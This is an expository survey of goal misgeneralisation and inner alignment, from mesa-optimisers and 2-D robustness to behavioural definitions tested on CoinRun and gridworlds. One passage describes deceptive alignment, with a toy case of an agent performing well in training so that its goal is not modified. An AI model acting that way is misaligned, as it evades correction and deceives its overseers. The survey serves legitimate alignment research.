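# Inner misalignment as a measurable property: objective robustness, goal misgeneralisation and the evidence for learned goals

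## From hidden optimisers to observable failures: the background

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the right-hand end.

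The reward was correct, because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. This differs from specification gaming, in which a system exploits a badly chosen reward. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes goal misgeneralisation as a subtler way for a system to end up with an undesired goal.

The original worry was that training might produce a model that internally searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that this goal might differ from the one its designers intended. In 2019 researchers had no good way to check this. Much of their later work has been to restate the claim so that experiments could test it.

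### Rewards, policies and distributions

CoinRun agents learn by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning that works by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its environment (in CoinRun, the pixels on the screen), takes an action such as a jump, and receives a number called the reward. The designers write the rule that produces this number. In CoinRun, the agent receives 10 for getting the coin and 0 for everything else. Formally, the rule is a reward function $R: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}$, where $S$ is the set of states of the environment and $A$ is the set of actions. It takes the state before an action, the action, and the state after it, and returns a real number.

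The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Here it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. During training the policy plays many games, and the learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The training objective, or base objective, is the quantity this process increases, usually the total reward the agent can expect to collect. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the reward function is no longer used. In a new level, the agent therefore acts only on the dispositions that the reward happened to reinforce during training.

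A program generates the CoinRun levels at random, and the training distribution is the range of situations it produces and how often each occurs. A new level from the same program is still in distribution, even if its layout is unfamiliar. Distribution shift occurs when new situations, called out of distribution, differ systematically from those in training, for instance because the coin can now be anywhere. Most deployed systems face some distribution shift, since developers can rarely collect training data that exactly matches the conditions of use.

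Two reward functions can give the same rewards throughout the training distribution but different rewards outside it. "Ten points for the coin" and "ten points for the right-hand end" give the same score in every CoinRun training level, so those levels contain no evidence for one over the other. Reaching the right-hand end is a proxy goal, which earns high reward in training because it coincides there with the intended goal. Which of the two goals an agent learns to pursue depends on the inductive biases of the network and the learning algorithm, meaning their tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

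### The 2019 framework

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the vocabulary for discussing inner misalignment. They begin with the example of a bottle cap. A human designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself does no searching. They count a system as an optimiser only if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective function that it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal algorithm and can't be determined from behaviour alone. Hubinger later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define" and that the paper had deliberately picked a very mechanistic definition.

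The learning algorithm is an optimiser in this sense because it searches through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser. If the network it finds also runs a search, say over sequences of moves, then the network is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta"). The term refers to the whole network and does not imply a second agent inside it. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the network's search uses. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion the base optimiser found that produced good performance in training.

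The paper puts the relation between the two in a pair of equations:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy it carries out with those weights. The left-hand equation describes training, which picks the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective. The right-hand equation describes the network's own search, assuming for simplicity that it finds the best policy by its own criterion. The mesa-objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$, does not appear in the left-hand equation because training scores only the policy. Training will therefore accept any mesa-objective that produces the right behaviour on the training data.

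For example, an agent might be trained in mazes where every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. If it learns to search for routes to red things, it gets the same reward in training as if it had learned to search for doors. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may navigate expertly to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call such a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned, and reserve "robustly aligned" for one whose objective also agrees with the base objective in new situations.

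More informative data would help in the doors example, but not in every case. Suppose that pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay before the reward is evidence that it depends on the lamp rather than the button, so the data distinguish the two candidate goals. But an agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight behave identically in training, and the base optimiser can select only on behaviour.

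Hubinger and colleagues divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the designers' intended goal and the base objective, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. They illustrate the second gap with evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness, though humans care about food and company and sometimes decide not to have children. They consider the analogy evocative but say it would not hold up under intense scrutiny.

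Why expect training to produce a mesa-optimiser at all? Their main argument is a toy model. An environment comes in $N$ variants, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimiser has a budget $P$ of optimisation power, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. It can spend the budget on tuning behaviour in advance, or it can spend $f(x)$ of it on building a network that does $x$ bits of search for itself at run time. It has to spread the tuning over all $N$ variants, whereas the network can direct its own search wholly at the variant in front of it. Each variant therefore receives

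$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Differentiating this shows that one more bit of run-time search gives a net benefit as long as $f'(x) < N$. More varied environments make it worth building in more search. The paper acknowledges that the model rests on many questionable simplifications, and the model leaves open whether gradient descent, which improves a network by small steps, could reach such a solution.

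They also had reasons to expect that a mesa-optimiser's goal would often be a proxy, which can take less computation to pursue. A child who dislikes pain has a direct reason to avoid stubbing a toe, whereas one who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Proxies also differ from the real objective in ways that training may never reveal. A cleaning robot whose search maximises the dust in its own bag will clean floors well, but when it finds a potted plant, it will vacuum up the soil too.

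In the most worrying case, which the paper calls deceptive alignment, a mesa-optimiser with a different goal deliberately scores well in training because a poor score would lead the base optimiser to modify that goal. The paper gives a toy example of five runs in which the goal can be modified only after each of the first two. An agent whose goal is corner B reaches it three times if it goes to the rewarded corner A in those two runs, but only once if it goes to B in the first run.

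All of this was theory, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* acknowledged that it would be hard to test. Networks were difficult to interpret and "optimiser" had no precise general definition, so nobody could easily say whether a given model was a mesa-optimiser. (Researchers have since found networks that plan internally.) But the paper also defined something easier to study, the behavioural objective, which is the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. More precisely, it is the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Even a brick trivially has a behavioural objective, which is to do whatever that brick does. The concept becomes useful when a compact objective accounts for a lot of varied behaviour, and an experimenter can look for such an objective without examining the network's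 internals.

### Two ways to fail in a new situation

One of the paper's co-authors took the next step. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, a short note that had not found a place in the paper, observes that a system can score badly out of distribution for two quite different reasons. It may simply break. Or it may go on acting competently and achieve the wrong thing. Researchers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar situations, and that number is the same whichever of the two has happened. Mikulik proposed two axes instead, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the training objective. These are now usually called capability robustness and objective robustness. In CoinRun with a moved coin, the four corners would look like this:

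| | Goal still matches the training objective | Goal no longer matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Skills carry over | The agent reaches the coin wherever it lies | The agent clears every obstacle and runs past the coin to the right-hand end |
| Skills break down | The agent heads for the coin but falls into a pit or gets stuck | The agent heads for the right-hand end and falls into a pit or gets stuck |

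The top right-hand corner is goal misgeneralisation. The bottom two corners are harder to tell apart in practice, since an agent that dies at the first obstacle reveals little about the goal it was pursuing. There are clear cases of the bottom left-hand corner, however. A commenter on Mikulik's note gave the example of robots that plan by search. Engineers hand-code the correct reward function, but in an unfamiliar setting the search is too weak to find a good path.

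On the one-dimensional view, more robustness is always better, but Mikulik argues that skills that carry over to new situations are only welcome if the goal carries over too, and that for some systems it might be preferable that they "get totally confused in new situations". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of an agent that plans using two learned components, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that estimates how much reward the result would bring. Better predictions will probably reduce incompetence. If the reward estimates are systematically biased, though, better predictions also make the agent plan more effectively towards the wrong goal, so the ordinary remedies for poor generalisation can make matters worse.

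Mikulik acknowledged that nobody had an obvious way to measure either axis. Another commenter suggested measuring capability by inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new situation, training a fresh system until it does equally well on that reward, and counting the training steps it needed. The count would indicate how much skill the original system had kept, whatever it was using the skill for. The proposal relies on inferring the reward correctly, which is hard when the system makes mistakes.

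Neither axis requires the agent to run an internal search, and others soon argued that the search did not matter. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, a post from December 2019, proposed keeping the contrast between robust capabilities and robust alignment but dropping the reference to mesa-optimisers. Human brains presumably do not contain an explicit objective function that the rest of the brain maximises, so humans may fall outside the definition of a mesa-optimiser. If they do, the post argued, mesa-optimisers may not be the main real-world cases of the problem. Hubinger thought that humans probably count as mesa-optimisers, but not as central examples.

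A month later Barnett (2020), in *Malign generalization without internal search*, described an agent that plays a lunar-lander game without any internal search. It switches between rules of thumb according to its situation. If the landing pad was always red in training, its rules for firing the thrusters may depend on where the ground is red, and it could then land skilfully in the wrong place. This hypothetical example is enough to show that an agent can fail competently without being a mesa-optimiser.

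### How the two vocabularies fit together

By 2020 some people were using "inner alignment" for the match between a mesa-objective and the base objective, and others for anything that went wrong when skills generalised and goals did not. Hubinger published a set of definitions that year to sort this out. They link the concepts by implication:

- Inner alignment implies objective robustness.
- Outer alignment and objective robustness together imply intent alignment.
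- Intent alignment and capability robustness together imply alignment in the full sense, which Hubinger calls impact alignment.

An agent is impact aligned if it takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. It is intent aligned if the best possible policy for its behavioural objective would be impact aligned. An intent-aligned agent can still cause harm by mistake, so the third implication also requires capability robustness, meaning that the agent performs well on its own behavioural objective out of distribution. A training objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, would be intent aligned.

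Hubinger argues that inner alignment implies objective robustness. A mesa-optimiser chooses its behaviour by its mesa-objective, so its behavioural objective should match its mesa-objective. If the mesa-objective also agrees with the base objective, the behavioural objective will too. The reverse does not hold. A model that runs no search has no mesa-objective, so inner alignment in the narrow sense does not apply to it, but its behaviour may still fit the training objective in every situation it meets.

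This limits what an experiment like CoinRun can establish. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal lacks objective robustness, so by Hubinger's first implication it is not inner aligned. But its behaviour in the game does not show whether it is a mesa-optimiser with the wrong mesa-objective or not a mesa-optimiser at all.

Good behaviour is ambiguous too. The 2019 paper describes a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot cleans well as long as it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. The step from mesa-objective to behavioural objective assumes that the search is reasonably sound and well informed, as Hubinger's word "should" implies. Critics also asked what "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning could mean for an agent that makes errors, and any testable definition has to address that question.

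### From "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralisation"

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the CoinRun paper, released in 2021, called its findings "objective robustness failures". It deliberately avoided "inner misalignment" because many readers associated the phrase with mesa-optimisation and might mistake the results for the first demonstration of a mesa-optimiser. It treated "objective robustness" as an imperfect term too, and invited other researchers to help settle the terminology.

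The 2022 version uses the term "goal misgeneralisation" throughout. Langosco and colleagues explain in a footnote that they adopted the term from work by Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, who were studying the same kind of failure. They do not argue that the new name is better, and the phenomenon is the one they had described a year earlier. They also clarify that "goal" here refers to goal-directed behaviour in general, not only to a particular state that an agent is supposed to reach, and they make no claim there about an internal search.

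The older term remained in use with a looser meaning. Ngo and colleagues use "inner alignment problem" to mean the problem of ensuring that policies learn desirable internally represented goals. They count a policy as having such goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, even when the predictions and goals are only implicit in the network's weights and activations. This is broader than the 2019 definition, which required an explicitly represented objective, but it still concerns what happens inside the network.

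## Definitions that can be tested on behaviour

To test whether a system has learned the wrong goal, an experimenter needs a definition of "goal" that depends only on what the system does. One candidate is the behavioural objective, which Hubinger and colleagues defined as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Taken literally, this definition gives every system a behavioural objective at which it cannot fail. Researchers have since proposed several definitions to avoid this problem, but not all of them succeed.

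### What inverse reinforcement learning recovers

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that scores well on a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would make a given policy optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares the inverse task to that of a psychologist who watches a mouse and tries to work out its motives.

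In an environment with finitely many states, the reward function is a vector $R$ with one number for each state. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $P_a$ is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another when the agent takes action $a$, and $P_\pi$ is the same table when the agent follows its policy. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The inequality means the agent would never gain by taking action $a$ once and then going back to its policy. Any $R$ that satisfies it explains the behaviour, and there may be infinitely many.

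Amin and Singh separate the reasons why behaviour may fail to identify a reward function. Some reward functions differ only in notation. Over four states, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same choices in every environment, because subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the first into the second. A reward function that gives the same reward in every state is a harder case, because it makes every policy optimal and so no observation can rule it out. Amin and Singh call both cases representational unidentifiability, which no experiment can remove.

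Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions both fit the behaviour observed so far but would lead to different behaviour somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation has the same structure, since two goals fit the CoinRun training levels equally well. An experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by watching the agent in more environments. Amin and Singh prove that if the states and actions are fixed and finite, and the experimenter can set any rules for how actions change the state, a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to identify the reward function, up to differences of notation. They assume that the agent behaves optimally in all of these environments.

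Trained networks do not behave optimally. A method that treats every mistake as intended will infer a reward function under which the mistake was correct. The extreme case is the trivial objective that Hubinger and colleagues allowed for bricks and bottle caps, which assigns 1 to doing exactly what the object does and 0 to anything else. The same kind of objective can be constructed for a neural network. Capability robustness is judged against a system's own behavioural objective, so on this reading every system has it, and the bottom row of Mikulik's two-by-two table is empty.

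In 2021 the CoinRun researchers went through the possible repairs and found a difficulty with each:

- Suppose competence means doing well on the training objective instead. An agent that falls into a pit then fails on capability, but its behaviour no longer fits the training objective either, so every capability failure is also an objective failure.
- Suppose the method corrects for mistakes and recovers what the system is "trying" to do. A system can now fail at its own goal, but somebody has to decide which actions are mistakes and which reflect an unusual preference.
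- Suppose the method uses only a limited record of behaviour, such as the training episodes. Many objectives will fit that record, and they will disagree about what happens next.

An unlimited record would remove the disagreement, but anyone who had it would already know what the system does in every situation. They could judge its safety without inferring an objective.

### Two framings of the problem

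These difficulties led the same researchers to contrast two ways of dividing up the alignment problem. Hubinger's approach, which they called objective-focused, centres on whether the training objective is right and whether the model pursues it. The generalisation-focused alternative, which they credited to Rohin Shah of DeepMind, starts from how the model behaves in training and how that behaviour will carry over to new situations.

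The two approaches define "outer alignment" differently. The objective-focused approach uses Hubinger's meaning, which concerns the training objective across all possible situations. The generalisation-focused approach requires only that the training objective produce the desired behaviour on the training distribution, and it classes anything that goes wrong elsewhere as a failure of robustness.

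The two definitions classify a variant of CoinRun differently. Suppose the designers want the agent to get the coin but reward it for reaching the right-hand end, and every training level has the coin there. This reward is not outer aligned on the objective-focused definition, because a perfect optimiser with unlimited data would run past any coin that lay elsewhere. It is outer aligned on the generalisation-focused definition, because the agent does exactly what the designers want in every training level. Rewarding the coin instead would have given the agent the same rewards at the same moments, so training would have produced the same network.

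The main argument for Shah's framing is that the scores a reward function would give in situations that never came up have no effect on the trained model. Developers can also check only the situations they have, and judging an objective over every possible situation is much harder. The framing also does not assume that the model has a compact goal. A model might follow a mix of rules of thumb that worked in training, and these might lead it to competently do the wrong thing even if no simple objective describes its behaviour.

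There are still reasons to talk about objectives. If a model plans towards an outcome that it represents internally, knowing that outcome helps predict what the model will do in untested situations. Competent failures are also worse than breakdowns, because a model that keeps its skills can use them to cause arbitrarily bad results. The CoinRun researchers therefore kept the distinction between capability failures and objective failures, but treated them as two ends of a spectrum.

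A reply, *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, raised a different objection to the objective-focused definitions. The behavioural objective depends on what a system accomplishes, so an "intent alignment" built on it is a claim about the system's impact. The post proposed defining intent by the mesa-objective instead. One commenter agreed because the set of plausible behavioural objectives changes with the tests. Suppose an agent's behaviour so far fits the objectives X, Y and Z, and the agent then does badly at X in a new environment. An experimenter who had concluded that the objective was X would record a loss of skill, although the agent may never have been pursuing X.

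Any definition that an experimenter can apply has to deal with this, because experimenters only ever have a limited set of tests.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues first ask whether any objective explains a system's behaviour better than an account with no objective, and only then ask which objective the system has. They took the method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turns an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a calculation. Dennett distinguished between predicting a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and predicting it by treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

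Whether a goal-based or a mechanical description works better depends on the system. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola, while Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays well even without the program's tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. A system can therefore be an agent in this sense without being a mesa-optimiser.

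Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when they describe it as a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by the function it optimises. Langosco and colleagues write the two hypotheses, that a system is a device and that it is an agent, as probability distributions over trajectories. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\,p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d \in \Pi} \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\,p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$$

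The left-hand sum, the agent mixture, runs over a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions. The term $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce the trajectory, and $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the prior weight that the experimenter gives $R$ before seeing any behaviour. The device mixture on the right does the same for a set $\Pi$ of fixed rules $d$. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues describe the agent mixture as the probability of the trajectory given that the policy is goal-directed, and the device mixture as its probability given that the policy is not.

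For a device, the experimenter can easily obtain $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$ by running the rule in the environment. For an agent, the experimenter has to decide how reliably it pursues its goal. A popular choice makes $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, so that trajectories with more reward are exponentially more likely but poor ones remain possible. Another option is to train a new system on $R$ and measure how often it produces $\tau$, but Langosco and colleagues describe this as intractable in practice.

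A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation, on their definition, if two conditions hold in the out-of-distribution test environment:

- its reward is low;
- $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over the trajectories it produces.

The requirement of low reward excludes policies that do what the designers wanted, and the inequality excludes policies that fall apart. If both conditions hold, the experimenter can go on to ask which objective the policy is pursuing, using Bayes' rule:

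$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

The answer is a spread of probability over objectives, which suits the fact that several may fit.

The priors keep a bottle cap from being classified as an agent. Each set of priors has to add up to 1, so a reward function tailored to one system can have only a small prior probability unless the experimenter had reason to expect it. The agent hypothesis also has to do better than a competing hypothesis, and the rule "stay put" predicts a bottle cap's behaviour very well.

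### The gridworld check

Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a maze of 20 by 20 squares, where the only moves are up, down, left and right. They scripted four kinds of path by hand rather than taking them from a trained network. The first three take the shortest route from a random starting square. The first goes to a fixed goal, as in training, the second to the old goal after the real one has moved (goal misgeneralisation), and the third to the real goal wherever it is (robust behaviour). The fourth imitates a policy that has memorised a single route. It starts in a random square and moves at random for 50 steps, unless it crosses the memorised route, which it then follows to the end.

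The agent mixture gave equal weight to one reward function for each accessible square, with a reward of 1 for being there, and one for the current goal. The agents took a suboptimal action with probability $\varepsilon$, and the calculation averaged over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. The devices' only input was the kind of square ahead of them in the direction of their last move, and they also deviated from their rule with probability $\varepsilon$.

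The results are negative log-likelihoods, $-\log p(\tau)$, so a lower number means a better prediction. If the two hypotheses start with equal probability, the odds in favour of an agent are

$$\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)} = e^{(-\log p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)) - (-\log p_{\text{agt}}(\tau))}$$

taking the logarithms as natural ones, which Orseau and colleagues use. The misgeneralising path scored 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture. The difference is 15.9, and $e^{15.9}$ is about 8 million. The incapable path scored 72 and 69, which gives odds of $e^{3}$, or about 20 to 1, in favour of a device.

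| Path | Agent score | Device score | Odds from these scores | Reported probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 3.6 million to 1 for an agent | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 14.1 | 30 | 8 million to 1 for an agent | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 20 to 1 for a device | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 485 million to 1 for an agent | 0.9999 |

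Odds of 20 to 1 against an agent correspond to a probability of 0.047, a little below the reported 0.0674. Rounding explains the gap, because scores that round to 72 and 69 can differ by anything from 2 to 4. That range allows probabilities between 0.018 and 0.119, and a difference of about 2.63 gives 0.0674. Odds of 8 million to 1 in favour correspond to 0.9999999. The table reports 0.9999 for all three competent paths, although their odds differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so the figure appears to be cut off after four decimal places.

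The calculation separates the incapable path from the others by a clear but modest margin, and gives overwhelming evidence that the competent paths are goal-directed. It does not separate the misgeneralising path from the robust one, because both are goal-directed, so telling them apart requires the reward.

Orseau and colleagues' own gridworld, where a triangle moves among coloured balloons, better shows how the method handles untidy behaviour. One triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. The method still favoured an agent, by about 98,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. Another triangle turned whenever it met a wall. A simple reactive rule predicted its path far better than a goal did, though an observer might say it wanted to avoid walls.

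In the most instructive example, a triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device mixture scored 64.5 on this path, where lower is better. An agent mixture in which each agent keeps one goal throughout scored 92.1, so the device explanation was favoured by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent score for the same path fell to 30.3, and the agent explanation was favoured by an even larger factor. Langosco and colleagues did not include switching in their version, so it might classify a policy that switches goals halfway as a device.

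Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer. They describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge, and in their title they call their definition of agency relative. Langosco and colleagues treat the dependence as a practical limit, conceding that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define. They also concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments, and that systems made up of several agents do not fit naturally into a division between agents and devices.

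### Requiring the skill for the intended goal

A policy can satisfy Langosco and colleagues' definition even if it is incapable of doing what its designers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds a condition to exclude such cases. Its definition also drops the reference to rewards and trajectories so that it applies to any system that learns.

Shah and colleagues offer a provisional definition of capability, which they hope others will improve. A model is capable of a task in a given setting if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching the task from scratch. Tuning might mean a better prompt or a short round of extra training on a little data. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model is capable of the corresponding task and does it well without any tuning. This definition does not require the model to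 represent a goal internally or to "desire" anything.

Goal misgeneralisation then occurs when three things are true in the test setting:

- the model is capable of the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues give a small example without a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for a user called Alice by finding weights for three features (cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night) that reproduce her past choices. Alice twice chose a non-stop night flight over flights with one stop. Her true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, but weights of 1, −5 and 2 predict both choices equally well, because the choices show very little beyond her strong dislike of stops. If the assistant learns the second set instead, it will choose future flights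 as though Alice liked expensive night flights.

Shah and colleagues assume for this example that quick tuning means changing the three weights directly. Somebody could then set them to Alice's true values, so the assistant is capable of the intended goal and its failure is goal misgeneralisation. If Alice had instead wanted the flight with the fewest daytime legs, the failure would have been one of capability, because the assistant has no feature for daytime legs and no setting of the weights would make it pick that flight.

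Shah and colleagues also handle underdetermination differently from the earlier definition. Several goals can be consistent with a model's behaviour in training, and several with its behaviour in the test. They accept that a model therefore has no unique revealed objective, and they define goals relative to a setting. To rule out cases like bottle caps, they look for examples with a non-trivial task on which the model scores nearly as well as possible. They leave the reader to judge what counts as non-trivial, whereas Langosco and colleagues use a prior.

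### Definitions by two reward functions

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give the most compact definition. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of training environments, $\mathcal{E}'$ the set of test environments and $R$ the true reward, and let $\pi^R|_{\mathcal{E}}$ be a policy that maximises $R$ in $\mathcal{E}$. An agent with policy $\pi$ undergoes goal misgeneralisation if there is another reward function $R'$ such that

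$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}, \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}$$

In training, maximisers of $R$ and $R'$ would behave the same way, and the agent behaves as they would. In the test, the two would behave differently, and the agent still behaves like a maximiser of $R'$. In CoinRun, $R$ gives a reward of 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and $R'$ gives 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end of the level. Applying the definition requires no prior or rival hypothesis, only a suitable $R'$.

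The definition is convenient but too broad, because it places no restriction on $R'$. For example, an agent might play perfectly in training and move at random in the test. If $R'$ equals $R$ in every state that occurs in training and is zero in all others, every policy is equally good in those other states. The agent therefore counts as a maximiser of $R'$ in both sets of environments, and its failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. Armstrong and colleagues clearly do not intend this, since they introduce the formula with an agent that "continues to act capably". But the formula leaves out that condition, so it can still attribute a goal to something that has none, as in the bottle cap example.

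In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea to prove a result about training. They study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about matters its developers cannot check. They describe the environment as a causal diagram of chance events, decisions and a utility function $U$, which serves as the training objective. A distribution shift is a change to the probabilities of some of the events. They define an agent as something that supplies a policy for each shift, and call it robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy for each one is optimal.

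Training is ambiguous between $U$ and another utility function $\tilde{U}$ if the two have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. This is called goal-environment ambiguity. $\tilde{U}$ diverges substantially from $U$ if, under some distribution shift, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly on $U$. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if an agent is robustly capable with respect to $U$ in training, but on new distributions is robustly capable with respect to some other $\tilde{U}$ and very suboptimal with respect to $U$.

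Their lemma states that if training is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde{U}$, and if the training strategy may return any agent that is optimal in training, then it may return one that goal misgeneralises. The proof takes four steps:

1. Consider an agent that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ under every possible distribution.
2. On the training distributions $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ have the same optimal policies, so this agent is also optimal for $U$ there, and training may return it.
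3. By substantial divergence, some shift exists under which every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly on $U$. It cannot be one of the training distributions, where the two agree.
4. Under that shift, the agent competently optimises $\tilde{U}$ and does very badly on $U$.

Suppose, for example, that an AI system learns to predict whether a human engineer will label code as correct or faulty, and that every label in training is right. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" then have the same optimal policies in training. They require different answers when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the lemma implies that training may produce either goal.

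The lemma shows only that training may produce a misgeneralising agent. It covers training strategies that do not favour any of the agents that perform equally well in training. Real learning algorithms have inductive biases that could make the misgeneralising agent very likely or very unlikely. The lemma does rule out a guarantee against misgeneralisation based on training performance alone.

The definition has the same gap as Armstrong and colleagues'. It allows any $\tilde{U}$ on the new distributions, including a constant function, so a wandering agent counts as optimal. The lemma rules out constant functions because it assumes that every policy optimal for $\tilde{U}$ does badly on $U$, whereas a constant $\tilde{U}$ also makes policies that do well on $U$ optimal.

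Exact optimality is also a strong assumption, because even one training level in a million that distinguished the two goals would remove the ambiguity. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) had already relaxed this assumption in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the optimum on the true goal by more than a set amount, and they study shifts from a training distribution where such levels are rare to a deployment distribution where they are common. With total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the shortfall from the optimum that training tolerates, then some policy within that tolerance pursues the proxy goal in deployment.

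### One agent under four definitions

In the literature's standard example of goal misgeneralisation, a CoinRun agent runs past a moved coin to the right-hand end of the level, sometimes dying on the way. Not all four definitions classify this as goal misgeneralisation without further work.

Armstrong and colleagues' definition does so most easily. "Reach the right-hand end" serves as $R'$, and the approximation signs can absorb the occasional death.

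Langosco and colleagues' definition almost certainly does too, because a run through varied obstacles to the same place looks goal-directed. In the condition of low reward, "low" has to mean no better than an agent that ignores the coin, or not much better, because the agent will often touch the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues found that a crude policy that only moves and jumps to the right picked up the coin in 55.5% of levels.

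The case does not meet a strict reading of Friedl and colleagues' definition, because an agent that sometimes dies in training is not optimal there, and one that sometimes dies in the test is not optimal at reaching the right-hand end. It would qualify if the definition allowed for some error, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do.

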